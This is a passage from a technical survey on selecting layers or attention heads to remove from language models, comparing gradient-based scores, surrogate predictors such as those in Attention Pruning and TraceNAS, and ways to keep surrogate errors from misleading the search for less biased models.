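$$\text{score}(a,b) = \sum_t (g_t \cdot \delta_t)^2.$$

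The score gives little weight to errors in directions that barely affect the loss. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and $g_t = (3, 0)$. An error of $(0.1, 2)$ adds 0.09 to the score, while an error of $(1, 0)$ adds 9, even though it is half as long. Fitting the map minimises only the length of the error, so two blocks with equally good fits can get very different scores.

One forward and one backward pass through the intact model are enough to score every block. When Su and colleagues removed 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the blocks this way took 33 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for a greedy search that tested 319 shortened models. Both methods also needed 29 seconds to collect data for the fitted maps, so the total time fell by a factor of almost seven.

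The scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.86 with the true damage, depending on the model. The lowest-scoring block was within 5% of the best one at 19 of 22 block lengths. The block chosen by a common alternative, which picks the one whose input and output are most similar, was within 5% at only 2 lengths.

The results were less consistent when Su and colleagues removed about 37.5% of the layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the block with the lowest score gave a perplexity of 95.9, compared with 34.4 for greedy search. The two methods were nearly equal on Qwen3-14B (34.0 and 34.1), and the score did slightly better on Qwen3.8-27B (15.7 and 16.0), a model not used to design either method. This suggests that the size of the edit isn't the only problem. The score ranks only blocks of consecutive layers, while greedy search on Llama also removed layers outside the block.

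Su and colleagues didn't test the shortened models on open-ended generation, which the toxicity score depends on. The score would also need a different form for attention heads, because scattered heads don't make up a block with a single output.

### Comparing gradients before and after removal

Tang and colleagues estimate how well each shortened model will do after retraining by training it briefly. TraceNAS, by Malettira and colleagues, instead compares the shortened model's gradients with those of the intact model. The idea is that if training would change both models' weights in similar directions, the shortened model has kept the structure it needs to recover.

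For each attention or feed-forward sublayer $l$ that remains, the method computes the correlation $\rho_l$ between the two sets of gradients. It uses correlation because removing parts of a model changes the size of the gradients, and correlation ignores differences in scale. The overall score weights each correlation by $r_l$, the fraction of the sublayer that the candidate keeps:

$$\Phi = \sum_l r_l\, \rho_l$$

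A candidate with one intact sublayer at a correlation of 0.6 and one half-size sublayer at 0.4 scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. To save memory, the method computes gradients only for small matrices attached to the model's weight matrices.

Unlike the two Fisher scores, this proxy requires a forward and a backward pass through every candidate. TraceNAS uses it to guide an evolutionary search over 1,500 candidates, evaluating each on 16 text sequences. The search took 8.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 20 seconds per candidate. Training each candidate would take much longer, but the search still has to test every mask separately.

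Malettira and colleagues compared several proxies on 70 shortened models after a round of fine-tuning. The table shows each proxy's rank correlation with the models' actual performance.

| Proxy | Perplexity | Average accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceNAS | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| TraceNAS without the weights $r_l$ | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Number of parameters | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

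These figures probably overstate how much the proxy helps in a real search. The number of parameters alone predicts perplexity well, so the 70 models must differ considerably in size, and the weights $r_l$ reward larger models. A search with a fixed budget compares models of similar size, so information about size helps little. The proxy is also barely better than the size of the gradient, except on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, where both are weak.

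The weakness on MMLU also appeared in the final models. After shrinking Llama-3.1-8B to 4.6 billion parameters and retraining it, TraceNAS matched Tang and colleagues' method on the average of eight other tests (66.6% versus 66.2%) but scored only 30.1% on MMLU, compared with 43.3% for their method. On Qwen-2.5-14B, however, it scored slightly higher on MMLU.

Using more text didn't always improve the proxy. Its correlation with average accuracy rose from 0.83 with 4 text sequences to 0.90 with 16, but fell to 0.75 with 256. Malettira and colleagues suggest that some of the additional text was less suitable. Sampling noise can't easily explain the drop, since averaging over more text should reduce that noise.

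A high TraceNAS score means that a candidate still resembles the original model, including any bias the original had. Someone repairing bias could therefore use the score instead of perplexity to check that an edit preserves general ability, but would still have to generate and rate text to find out whether the edit made the model fairer.

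## Training a surrogate to predict the effect of a mask

Gradient-based scores can rule out many masks quickly, but they don't predict how toxic an edited model's text will be. A surrogate model can, because it learns from measurements. It is a small, fast predictor fitted to true evaluations, so it can work for any objective that one can measure. Using one takes five steps:

1. Draw random masks within the budget.
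2. Apply each mask to the model and measure the objective.
3. Fit a predictor of the measured value from the bits of the mask, and hold back some masks to check it.
4. Search for the mask with the lowest predicted objective.
5. Apply that mask to the real model and measure the objective again.

Engineers use the same procedure for slow simulations, such as those of aircraft designs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach of running the simulator on a small, carefully chosen set of inputs and then optimising the surrogate instead of the simulator. Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated design of networks, adopted the idea because testing a design means training a whole network. They fit accuracy predictors to the designs they have already trained. Masks are easier to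 work with than network designs because every mask is a string of the same length and applies to the same trained model.

### Which masks to sample

The training masks should resemble the ones that the search will consider. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, tested this for layer removal, where the aim is a faster model. For models with 32 layers, they sampled 8,000 masks, split evenly among those that remove 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 layers. After they removed nine layers chosen using the surrogate, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 24.6 on WikiText-2, compared with 60.0 when they drew the training masks without controlling the number of removals.

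If each layer has an even chance of removal, a mask removes 16 of the 32 layers on average, and only 1% of masks remove nine or fewer. Nearly all the training data then come from badly damaged models.

The number of masks mattered less. With between 3,000 and 15,000 masks, perplexity after nine removals stayed between 24.6 and 25.4. After twelve removals, it ranged from 38 to 55 with no clear trend. The best result came from 8,000 masks and the worst from 5,000.

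### Linear predictors

The simplest surrogate gives each component a fixed score and adds up the scores of the removed components:

$$\hat c(s) = b + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for "component attribution via regression". They switch off a random 5% or 10% of a network's components and record the network's raw score for the right answer minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. After repeating this tens of thousands of times, they use linear regression to fit a score for each component, separately for each test example.

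COAR resembles one-shot scoring, but its scores mean something different. A regression score is roughly the average effect of removing a component from a model that has already lost many others, not from the intact model. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, one-shot scoring removed A and B, the most harmful pair. Suppose that one instead fits a linear predictor to the three pairs, which do damage of 8 (A and B), 5 (A and C) and 5 (B and C). With $b=0$, the scores must satisfy

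$$w_A + w_B = 8, \qquad w_A + w_C = 5, \qquad w_B + w_C = 5,$$

which gives 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The predictor now recommends removing C together with either A or B, and both of those pairs are optimal. However, it would be a bad guide to removing just one component, because A alone does the least damage. A linear surrogate is most useful near the budget of its training masks.

Shah and colleagues removed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for the sum of the filters' individual effects.

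Testing many components at once also reduces measurement noise. Suppose each test has a random error of $\sigma$ and we can run 10,240 tests on 1,024 heads. Testing each head alone ten times leaves an error of about $0.32\sigma$ in its score. Fitting a regression to 10,240 masks that each remove 5% of the heads leaves an error of about $0.05\sigma$, because each head is removed in about 500 of the tests. Interactions between heads add some error, but the lower noise is still a big advantage when the objective is as noisy as a toxicity score.

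Shah and colleagues used 50,000 masks for a network with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720 and 200,000 for one with 82,944, so the number of masks per component fell from 22 to 2.4. They found that between a fifth and half as many masks would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

COAR's training masks all remove the same number of components, which leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. If every mask removes 50 components, adding 1 to each score and subtracting 50 from $b$ gives the same predictions. This doesn't affect the ranking, but estimating how damage grows with the budget requires masks of different sizes.

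A linear surrogate makes the search trivial, because the best mask of a given size removes the components with the lowest scores. Shah and colleagues choose their edits in much this way. But a linear surrogate can fail completely on a bias score. In the earlier example, removing either of two heads closes a toxicity gap and removing both reopens it, so the bias score is 0.20 with neither head removed, 0 with either one removed, and 0.20 with both removed. The best linear fit gives both heads zero weight and predicts 0.10 for all four masks.

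### Predictors that include interactions

A pairwise predictor adds a term $w_{ij}s_is_j$ for each pair of components, which is enough to fit that example exactly:

$$\hat c(s) = 0.20 - 0.20\,s_A - 0.20\,s_B + 0.40\,s_A s_B$$

Fitting a coefficient for every pair is practical for whole layers, since a 32-layer model needs only 529 coefficients in total. The 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B need 524,801, so fitting them to a few tens of thousands of masks requires assuming that most are zero. The data also contain few examples of each pair. If 27,493 masks each remove 51 heads, about 1,370 masks remove any given head, but only about 67 remove any given pair. This makes estimates of interactions about 4.5 times as noisy as estimates of individual effects.

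Gaussian processes, the usual choice in Bayesian optimisation, predict a mask's value from the values of similar masks, where similarity usually depends on how many bits differ. They can represent complicated interactions and work well with a few hundred tests if there are few components. Saves and colleagues list Gaussian processes and random forests among the models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

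However, similarity helps little with random masks over many heads. Two masks that each remove 51 of 1,024 heads share only two or three removed heads on average. Nearly all the masks are about equally different from each other, so the prediction for a new one stays close to the overall average. One can instead define similarity as a sum over individual heads, but this turns the method into a form of linear regression.

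A decision tree splits the masks by whether they remove a particular component, then splits each group again by another component. It predicts a mask's value as the average in its final group. Tree ensembles combine many such trees and can find interactions without a list of all possible pairs. For example, ProxySPEX, the method that Butler and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fits a tree ensemble to evaluated masks and then extracts the largest interactions.

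When each mask removes few heads, the number of masks that remove a given combination of heads falls quickly as the combination grows. Only about three of the same 27,493 masks remove all the heads in a given set of three. A random forest also can't predict a value below the lowest one in its training data, because it averages the predictions of its trees. This is a serious limitation when searching for a mask better than any tested so far.

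Neural networks can represent interactions of any order and can predict values outside the range of their training data, though those predictions may be wrong. Ding and colleagues use a very small network, with 32 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and one output. It has about 2,200 parameters, and training it on 8,000 masks takes less than a minute.

They use this network to estimate each layer's average contribution across many masks, known as its Shapley value, and remove the layers with the lowest contributions, rather than searching for the best mask. When they remove more layers, they therefore add to the same set. The twelve layers they remove from Llama-2-7B, for example, include the nine they remove when pruning less. The best masks don't have to be nested like this, so ranking layers this way loses some of what the network learned about interactions between them.

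### The two networks in Attention Pruning

In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu and colleagues search the surrogate directly. For each language model, they train one network to predict bias and another to predict perplexity. Each network has one input per attention head, two hidden layers and one output.

| Model | Heads | Hidden layers | Masks sampled | Median perplexity | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
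| DistilGPT-2 | 72 | 64, 32 | 53,930 | 83.6 | 10,175 |
| GPT-2 | 144 | 64, 32 | 55,198 | 69.8 | 22,771 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 64, 32 | 56,897 | 338.9 | 1.28 trillion |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 384 | 256, 128 | 37,401 | 22.7 | 20.2 million |
| GPT-J-6B | 448 | 256, 128 | 36,888 | 14.1 | 107 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 256, 128 | 27,493 | 7.9 | 2,544 |

Llama-2-7B has the most heads but the fewest masks, because each test takes longer. It has 27 masks per head, compared with 749 for DistilGPT-2. Each of its two surrogate networks has about 295,000 adjustable weights and only about 26,000 training masks, so it could easily memorise the data. To limit this, Dasu and colleagues held back 5% of the masks and stopped training when the error on those masks began to rise. For the smaller language models, they chose smaller hidden layers because larger ones tended to overfit.

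Because separate networks predict bias and perplexity, the weight $\varepsilon$ between the two can be changed without retraining. The paper doesn't compare these networks with a linear predictor on the same masks. That comparison would show how much the networks gain by representing interactions, and it would need no new tests on the language model.

The sampled masks also cover a wider range of sizes than the search does. They could remove up to 10% to 20% of the heads, but the search on Llama-2-7B could remove at most 5%. Some larger masks are useful for learning where the model starts to fail, but given the results of Ding and colleagues, more of the sample should probably have come from the range that the search uses.

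### Why perplexity needs a cap

Bias scores are easy for a network to predict, since the highest in each dataset is between 0.9 and 1.1. Dasu and colleagues divide all the scores by the highest one. The same approach fails for perplexity. On GPT-Neo-125M, dividing by the highest perplexity, 1.28 trillion, turns perplexities of 37 and 45 into $2.9 \times 10^{-11}$ and $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$, which a network can't distinguish. Training minimises the mean squared error, and a network that always predicted zero would have an error of only about 0.000035 on these rescaled values, even though it would be useless for the search.

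Dasu and colleagues considered deleting the masks with very high perplexity, but the surrogate needs examples of ruined models to learn to avoid them. They cap the values instead:

$$p' = \frac{\min(p,\ p_{\max})}{p_{\max}}$$

The cap $p_{\max}$ is chosen so that the capped perplexities have a standard deviation of at most 10 before they are divided by $p_{\max}$. With a cap of 60, for example, perplexities of 37 and 45 become 0.62 and 0.75, and every mask with a perplexity above 60 gets a value of 1.

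The cap gives every mask above it the same value. This does little harm if those masks are all unacceptable, but it can waste a lot of data. On GPT-Neo-125M, the median perplexity is 339, so the cap is probably below the median, and more than half of the training masks would then have the same value. The cap also affects the trade-off with bias, because doubling it halves the penalty for each additional point of perplexity.

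Ding and colleagues avoid a cap by predicting the original model's perplexity divided by the edited model's. If the original perplexity is 36, an edited model with a perplexity of 45 gets 0.80, one with 339 gets 0.11, and one with a trillion gets almost 0. This ratio keeps the masks in the right order and gives the most detail where the model still works. Another option is to predict the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token. On GPT-Neo-125M, that would reduce the range from 37–1.28 trillion to 3.6–27.9.

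### Annealing on the predicted cost

Once the networks are trained, the search doesn't need to run the language model. Simulated annealing works as before, except that the weighted sum uses the bias and perplexity predicted by the two networks instead of the measured values. For Llama-2-7B, predicting this sum for a mask takes 0.34 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 2.3 million times faster than the 13 minutes needed to measure it on a graphics processor. Dasu and colleagues run each search for three hours, enough for about 32 million predictions. Making that many measurements would take almost 800 years on one graphics processor.

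Attention Pruning then removes the chosen heads from the real model and measures its bias and perplexity. This check is essential because a search over millions of predictions can select a mask that looks good only because the surrogate is wrong about it. Attention Pruning runs the five steps once. A natural extension is to add the newly measured masks to the training data, refit the networks and search again. Saves and colleagues describe this kind of adaptive sampling as a way to get a more accurate surrogate from fewer runs of the simulator.

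### What the surrogate costs

The 2.3-million-fold speed-up applies only after the training data has been collected. For Llama-2-7B, data collection and training took about 1,900 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). That averages just over four minutes per mask, rather than 13, because these tests used only some of the bias prompts.

A direct search could use the same 1,900 GPU-hours to run about 8,800 full evaluations of masks. One-shot scoring of all the heads would take 1,025 evaluations, and an evolutionary search with 16 offspring in each of 200 generations would take 3,200, so running both would leave about half the budget. Greedy removal of 51 heads would exceed the budget. With the same reduced set of prompts, a direct search could test about 27,500 masks.

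Dasu and colleagues don't report a direct search on the real model with this computation budget, so their results don't show whether the surrogate finds better masks than that search would.

They compare their method with random masks but don't say how many they tried. The best random mask they report for Llama-2-7B has a bias score of 0.377 and a perplexity of 9.5. One of the training masks printed in the paper has a bias score of 0.323 and a perplexity of 8.0, which is better on both measures. That bias score comes from a small sample of prompts and may be partly luck. But retesting the 100 most promising training masks on all the prompts would take only about 22 GPU-hours and would give a much stronger baseline.

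The surrogate does reduce waiting time. Its training masks don't depend on each other, so ten graphics processors could collect the data in about eight days. A single annealing run on the real model has to finish each test before it can choose the next mask, so 8,800 full evaluations would take 79 days however many processors were available. The surrogate's advantage over evolutionary search is smaller, because evolutionary search can test all the offspring in a generation at the same time.

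### When the cost is recovered

The surrogate becomes worthwhile when it replaces enough direct searches. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of the surrogate, $t$ the time per true evaluation, $M$ the number of tests in a direct search and $m$ the number of final checks after a surrogate search. Ignoring the time that the surrogate search spends on an ordinary processor, $K$ surrogate searches take less computation than $K$ direct searches if

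$$F + Kmt < KMt, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K > \frac{F}{(M-m)\,t}.$$

With $F = 1{,}900$ hours, $t = 13$ minutes and one final check, the surrogate saves computation from the third search onwards if each direct search takes 3,200 tests, and from the first if each takes 10,000. But a direct search can also use fewer prompts. If that reduces each test to about four minutes, the surrogate saves computation only from the ninth search onwards at 3,200 tests per search, and from the third at 10,000.

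People may realistically need several searches, because few know in advance how large an increase in perplexity they would accept for a fairer model. Dasu and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.7 on four models to map this trade-off. Each additional value takes three hours on a desktop computer, plus a final check on the real model. The same networks can also be used with different limits on the number of heads, as long as the training masks cover them. But these break-even figures somewhat overstate the surrogate's advantage, because a direct search can also save its measurements and start the next search from the best masks.

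For another demographic axis, such as race or age, the bias network needs new measurements, but the perplexity network would still be valid. Retraining the language model, or averaging the heads' outputs instead of zeroing them, changes the effect of every mask, so both networks need new data.

A surrogate matters much less when true evaluations are quick. Ding and colleagues measure perplexity on ten passages of at most 128 tokens, so testing 8,000 masks took 15 minutes on one GPU, or about 0.11 seconds per mask. At that speed, greedy removal of 12 of 32 layers would take 318 tests and about 36 seconds. Their surrogate method takes about half an hour and didn't always do better than the greedy method, SLEB. With 12 layers removed, the surrogate method gave lower perplexity on WikiText-2 than SLEB for Llama-2-7B (38 compared with 58) but higher perplexity for Llama-3-8B (305 compared with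 127).

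## How surrogate errors mislead a search

A surrogate with a low average error on random masks can still lead a search to a bad mask, because the search returns the mask with the best predicted score. A mask can have a good predicted score because it is good or because the surrogate overrates it, and a search over many masks will find plenty that are overrated.

Suppose a search compares 1,001 masks. One has a true bias of 0.30, the other 1,000 have a true bias of 0.35, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best mask's predicted bias will probably be between 0.25 and 0.35. But the lowest of the other 1,000 errors is typically about −0.16, which gives one of the worse masks a predicted bias of about 0.19. The search picks the best mask only about once in 60 attempts.

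### Searching longer can make the result worse

In practice, the masks' true costs also vary. Suppose they are normally distributed with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.03, and the surrogate's errors are independent of them and have the same standard deviation. The table shows the average outcome as the search compares more masks.

| Masks compared | Predicted cost of chosen mask | True cost of chosen mask | True cost of best mask |
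|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.294 | 0.347 | 0.325 |
| 10,000 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.284 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 | 0.297 | 0.254 |

With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the true costs and $\tau$ for the errors, the expected true improvement over an average mask is

$$\text{true improvement} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2} \times \text{predicted improvement}.$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are equal, so only half of the predicted improvement is real. A longer search still finds a better mask, but the surrogate overestimates that mask's improvement by a larger amount.

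This changes if the surrogate is less accurate for some masks than for others. Suppose that 1% of the masks ruin the model and have a true cost of 0.80, and that the surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.20. The root-mean-square error over all masks rises only from 0.030 to 0.036. With 10,000 masks, the search still picks one that leaves the model working about four times in five. With a million, it almost always picks one that ruins the model, because the most underestimated of the 10,000 ruinous masks has a predicted cost of about 0.03.

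### Attention Pruning's errors compared with its effects

Dasu and colleagues measured the mean squared error (MSE) of their surrogate networks on masks held out from training. Rescaling barely changed the bias scores, so the typical errors for bias are close to what they would be on the original scale.

| Model | Bias network: MSE | Bias network: typical error | Fall in bias after the repair | Perplexity network: MSE |
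|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.0038 | 0.062 | 0.140 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 0.147 | 0.0040 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.0070 | 0.084 | 0.158 | 0.0070 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.0049 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.0260 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.0073 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.0048 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0046 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.0100 |

The paper describes these errors as low, at most 0.01, but its table gives 0.026 for perplexity on GPT-Neo-1.3B. The error of 0.0046 on Llama-2-7B is a mean squared error, so the typical error is about 0.07. That is nearly as large as the whole fall in bias (0.084) and much larger than the method's lead over FASP (0.026). If the errors on two masks are independent, the surrogate would correctly rank two masks whose bias differs by 0.026 only 61% of the time. Ranking them correctly 80% of the time would require a difference of about 0.08.

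The surrogate is probably more accurate than these figures imply, because the bias scores used for training and checking came from small samples of prompts, and the measured MSE includes the variance of that sampling noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, it accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.0046 MSE, and the surrogate's own typical error is about 0.046.

An MSE is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the masks differ. The usual measure that accounts for this is

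$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance of the measured values}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that gives every mask the average value. If the bias scores for Llama-2-7B have a standard deviation of 0.14, the network's $R^2$ is 0.77. If they have a standard deviation of 0.07, it is 0.06, and the network is barely better than guessing the average. Dasu and colleagues don't report the variance of the bias scores.

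For perplexity on GPT-Neo-1.3B, the published figures imply an $R^2$ of at most about 0.62, whatever the cap was, provided that the held-back masks resemble the rest. The lowest perplexity in the sample is 18, the cap keeps the standard deviation at 10 or less, and the MSE is 0.026. However, the mask that the search chose for this model raised perplexity only from 17.4 to 18.5, so a large average error doesn't always lead to a bad choice.

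### Searching on predicted bias alone

Dasu and colleagues also ran the search with only one of the two networks. The table compares the true results of minimising predicted bias alone with those of minimising the weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity.

| Model | Bias alone: true bias | Bias alone: perplexity | Weighted sum: true bias | Weighted sum: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.275 | 211.6 | 0.285 | 75.0 |
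| GPT-2 | 0.245 | 80.7 | 0.233 | 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.196 | 20.2 million | 0.236 | 41.9 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.249 | 21.7 | 0.282 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.276 | 14.5 | 0.275 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.370 | 7.5 | 0.317 | 7.2 |

On Llama-2-7B, minimising bias alone gave a higher bias (0.370) than minimising the weighted sum (0.317), and a worse perplexity as well. With an accurate surrogate and a thorough search, minimising bias alone should give at least as low a bias, because both searches choose from the same masks. GPT-2 shows the same pattern, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

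Dasu and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B experiment and got the same result. They suggest that the relation between bias and perplexity is complex for this model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest bias in a set of masks can't be higher than the bias of another mask in the set, however bias and perplexity are related. More likely, the search found masks whose bias the network underestimates, and including predicted perplexity happened to steer it away from them. The annealing may also have missed the best predicted mask, although it had time for millions of predictions.

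Predictor error may also have affected the results for GPT-Neo-125M. Dasu and colleagues suggest it is why FASP reached a lower bias than their method on that model.

### A surrogate that is exact for small masks

The most extreme failure comes from layer removal, where Su and colleagues could compare a predictor's top-ranked mask with the true optimum. They tried a pairwise model, which ignores interactions among three or more groups and is therefore exact for any mask that removes only one or two groups. But its top-ranked mask was between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the optimum.

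The cause is the large negative interaction terms between critical groups. With the figures from the earlier example (6 for each group and −5 for each pair), the predicted increase in loss for removing $k$ critical groups is

$$6k - 5\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

This gives 6 for one group, 7 for two, 3 for three and −6 for four. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of groups, so the model predicts that removing four critical groups would greatly improve the network. A search for the lowest prediction will therefore choose as many critical groups as it can.

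Changing the scale doesn't solve this. The perplexity ratio that Ding and colleagues use is 1 for an intact model and close to 0 for a ruined one. If the surrogate predicts this ratio, each critical group has an effect of about −1 and each pair of critical groups has an interaction of about +1. The prediction for removing three critical groups is then about 1 − 3 + 3 = 1, the same as for an intact model. Excluding critical groups from the search is safer, and testing each group alone is enough to find them. A tree ensemble or neural network can learn that the damage levels off, but only if its training data include masks that remove several critical groups.

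Predictions can also get gradually worse as the budget grows. With compensation, Su and colleagues measured the damage from removing each separate stretch of layers and added up the results. These sums predicted the true damage with an $R^2$ of 0.8 to 0.9 when two groups were removed, but only −0.09 to 0.44 when six were. A negative $R^2$ means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. The fitted maps rely on the rest of the network being intact, which becomes less true as the search removes more layers. A surrogate therefore needs to be checked at the budget where the search will use it.

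### Measuring the order of the best masks

A search only needs the surrogate to rank masks correctly, so rank correlation is often more informative than MSE. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of mask pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. But a surrogate can have a high rank correlation and still not help find the best mask. If half of 100 masks ruin the model, a surrogate that separates the two halves perfectly but orders the masks within each half at random has a tau of about 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.75, even though it gives no help in choosing among the 50 usable masks.

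A better check has three steps:

1. Use the surrogate to find a varied set of masks with low predicted costs at the intended budget.
2. Measure these masks on the real model with all the prompts.
3. Calculate the rank correlation within this set, and check whether the measured costs are systematically higher than the predicted ones.

For Llama-2-7B, testing 50 masks this way would take about 11 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what the surrogate itself took.

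One can also train the surrogate to get the order right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, faced a similar search problem: choosing the fastest of billions of equivalent programs for an operation on a graphics processor. For each pair of programs with measured running times $c_i$ and $c_j$ and predictions $\hat f_i$ and $\hat f_j$, their ranking loss is

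$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(c_i-c_j)\,(\hat f_i-\hat f_j)}\Big).$$

If the predictions differ by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the difference is in the right direction and 2.13 when it is in the wrong one. This loss did slightly better than minimising squared error in most of the tests and about as well in the others. *Ansor* (2020), a later system for the same problem, gives faster programs more weight in training because the search mostly needs accurate predictions for those.

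### Refitting near the best masks

The accuracy a surrogate needs depends on how often the search checks it. In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) simulated surrogates that correctly identify the better of two candidates 50% to 100% of the time. They tested these in evolutionary searches on six standard mathematical problems, each with a budget of 2,000 true evaluations.

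One search ran for 30 generations using only the surrogate's predictions before testing its best candidate. When the predictions were no better than chance, it did worse than a search without a surrogate on five of the six 30-variable problems. Once the predictions were right at least 80% of the time, further accuracy made little difference. A search that tested half of the candidates in every generation handled chance-level predictions better and reached its best performance at about 70% accuracy.

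These thresholds are probably too optimistic for real surrogates. In the simulation, each comparison has a new random error, so a bad candidate that benefits from one error will probably lose the next comparison. A real surrogate makes the same error about the same mask every time, so the search can keep favoring a mask that the surrogate overrates. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors also vary between regions of the search space. Attention Pruning relies on its surrogate far more heavily than any of these searches, making millions of predictions before its first true evaluation.

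The usual remedy is to alternate between searching and measuring. Chen and colleagues use simulated annealing on the predicted running time, as Attention Pruning does on predicted bias and perplexity, but they repeat the following steps:

1. Run the annealing on the current surrogate and collect a batch of promising candidates.
2. Replace a small share of the batch, such as 5%, with random candidates.
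3. Measure the whole batch on the real hardware.
4. Add the results to the training data and refit the surrogate.

If the surrogate underestimates a candidate, the search is likely to select it, and measuring it then corrects the error. Chen and colleagues found programs about twice as fast as those from random search. This result shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the gain comes from refitting.

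Wu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger NAS with Weaker Predictors*, tested refitting more directly. They searched a collection of 423,624 image classifiers that other researchers had already trained, so they could look up the accuracy of each one. Their method first trains a surrogate on 100 random classifiers. It then alternates between testing 10 of the 100 classifiers that the surrogate ranks highest and refitting the surrogate.

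| Networks tested | How they were chosen | Accuracy below the best network (points) | Average rank of the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All at random | 0.54 | 558 |
| 2,000 | All at random | 0.40 | 135 |
| 200 | 100 at random, then 10 rounds of 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 at random, then 90 rounds of 10 | 0.07 | 1.7 |

Refitting the surrogate with 200 tests gave a better result than training it once on 2,000 random networks. The result for 200 random networks varied a lot between runs, so a few bad runs may explain much of its poor average, but the result for 2,000 was stable. The differences in accuracy are small because this collection contains many good networks.

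Wu and colleagues think refitting works so well because the best networks resemble each other. The best masks may resemble each other less. In Tomar's vision model, for example, the best masks from different runs had few layers in common. A search over masks may therefore need more random candidates in each batch, or several starting points. Even so, refitting seems practical. A tenth of the 1,900 GPU-hours spent on Llama-2-7B would be enough for almost 900 full evaluations of promising masks.

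### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another approach is to avoid masks for which the surrogate is unsure. One can train several surrogates on different samples of the data and use the spread of their predictions, $\sigma(s)$, as a measure of uncertainty. The search then minimises

$$\hat c(s) + \kappa\,\sigma(s),$$

where $\hat c(s)$ is the average prediction and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that one mask has a predicted cost of 0.28 with a spread of 0.05, and another has 0.30 with a spread of 0.01. With $\kappa = 1$, their penalised costs are 0.33 and 0.31, so the search picks the second. Bayesian optimisation does the opposite and favours uncertain masks, because it tests each choice straight away and learns from the result.

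The available experiments give little support for using uncertainty, but they mostly test the Bayesian version. When Wu and colleagues added expected improvement, based on five networks, the average rank of their final choice worsened from 1.7 to 8.7. Chen and colleagues also trained five surrogates and found no benefit, possibly because they had plenty of training data. Both groups measured new candidates during the search, so we can't tell from these results whether a penalty would help a search that relies only on predictions.

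Researchers have developed penalties for searches that must rely on a fixed set of measurements. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains the surrogate to avoid overestimating designs that are unlike its data. During training, it runs an optimiser on the surrogate and penalises high predictions for the designs it finds. For masks, where lower values are better, the penalty would apply to low predictions. *ROMO* (2023) describes the purpose of such methods as avoiding designs "appearing erroneously good". However, too strong a penalty will also lead the search to reject masks that really are better than any in the data.

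Surrogates can agree with each other and still be wrong. Five pairwise models of layer removal could all have the same error on the critical groups, because the error comes from their pairwise form and not from the particular sample.

### Testing the top masks on the real model

The simplest safeguard is to test many of the top masks instead of only the first. In the earlier example with a million masks and equally large errors everywhere, the mask with the lowest predicted cost has an average true cost of 0.297, compared with 0.254 for the best mask. Testing the top 10 masks and keeping the best one lowers the average to about 0.272. Testing the top 40 lowers it to about 0.265, which closes three-quarters of the gap to the best mask.

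Testing helps even more when the surrogate is very wrong about some masks. In the version where 1% of the masks ruin the model, about half of the surrogate's top 40 would be such masks. Testing all 40 would identify these, and the best of the rest would have an objective value of about 0.27 (lower is better), instead of the 0.80 that comes from using the surrogate's top pick untested. For Llama-2-7B, 40 full tests would take under nine GPU-hours.

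Evidence from real searches is consistent with this but less clear. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained their surrogate on 100 networks and then tested its top 40. The final choice had an average rank of 2.3, compared with 5.6 in their standard procedure with 200 tests. But that experiment also used a stronger type of surrogate, so testing the top 40 may not be the reason for the improvement. Dasu and colleagues leave exploring the top masks to future work.

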